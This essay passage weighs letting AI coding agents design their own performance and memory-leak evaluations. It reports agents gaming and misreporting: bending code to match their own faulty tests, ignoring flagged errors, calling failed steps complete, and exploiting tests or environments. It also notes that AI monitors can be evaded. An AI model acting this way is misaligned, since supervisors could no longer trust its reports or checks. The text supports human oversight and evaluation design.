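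A better argument is that an agent can read all the code. It could list every cache, timer and reconnection routine in a service and write a workload that exercises each one thousands of times. A person would probably forget some of them. Agents have already found real bugs by working out from documentation how code should behave and testing whether it does.

Researchers have also limited the agent's role. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) prompts a model for inputs that make inefficient code run longer but instructs it to leave out assertions about timing, so the model chooses part of the workload but doesn't decide how fast the code must run to pass.

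In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), agents write tests from a requirement while placeholders hide the code that implements it, so they can't copy the code's mistakes into their tests. The researchers then run the tests on the real code and on mutants, which are copies with an added fault. Each test run is limited to ten minutes, but the method would also work with longer runs and with leaks as the added faults.

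### The case against

An agent that misunderstands what a program should do can write tests with the same misunderstanding. Zeng and colleagues saw this repeatedly in Multi-step SWE. In one attempt, an agent running Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although a specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Successful attempts tended to use an independent check, such as an official test suite or a comparison with the original program. An agent that overlooks dropped connections when writing a service may also overlook them when designing the load test.

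Agents also dismissed evidence they had seen. One saw an invalid number where the documentation required zero, accepted it because older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 accepted 11 methods that its own type checker had flagged. An agent watching a memory graph could similarly dismiss a leak as a cache filling up, which is sometimes the real reason memory use grows.

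A supervisor also cannot rely on an agent's report that a step succeeded. When agents reported a step as complete without mentioning any problem, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more useful, since the steps it reported this way had failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps.

Agents tried to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of attempts on SWE-Marathon. A separate AI monitor could check an agent's work, but Desai and colleagues cite research showing that monitors can be unreliable when sabotage is subtle. They also cite evidence that reading an agent's reasoning can catch cheating that tests miss, but that this becomes less effective if training rewards the agent for getting past the monitor.

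Code can also overfit to a known evaluation. When Zeng and colleagues attacked their own benchmark, they made an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its outputs and returning them when inputs repeated. The human reference solution made it 38 times faster. They now change the inputs on every timed call.

Code that stores its outputs for reuse would do well in a 48-hour run that kept repeating the same requests, but with real users the stored outputs would grow without limit.

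Code can also become tuned to the length of the test. If every test lasts 48 hours, an agent that keeps revising its code until it passes could end up with a program that leaks slowly enough to pass. A team can guard against this by varying the length and keeping the workload secret. It could also leave ten randomly chosen versions running for a month, which would occupy only ten machines.

### Dividing the choices

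A reasonable compromise is to have an AI, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the code, suggest workloads and properties, while people set the budgets and decide how long the software has to run. The measuring tools should run outside the program, where the coding agent can't change them. People should also add their own workloads, since two models may overlook the same problems.

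People can check an AI-designed evaluation without following all the reasoning behind it by planting defects and counting how many it exposes. If its workload exposes only 20 of 60 planted leaks, the evaluation needs more work, however thorough it looks. A high score is less conclusive, because people can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of. When a slow defect reaches users, the team can add a copy to the planted set and check whether the evaluation would now catch it.
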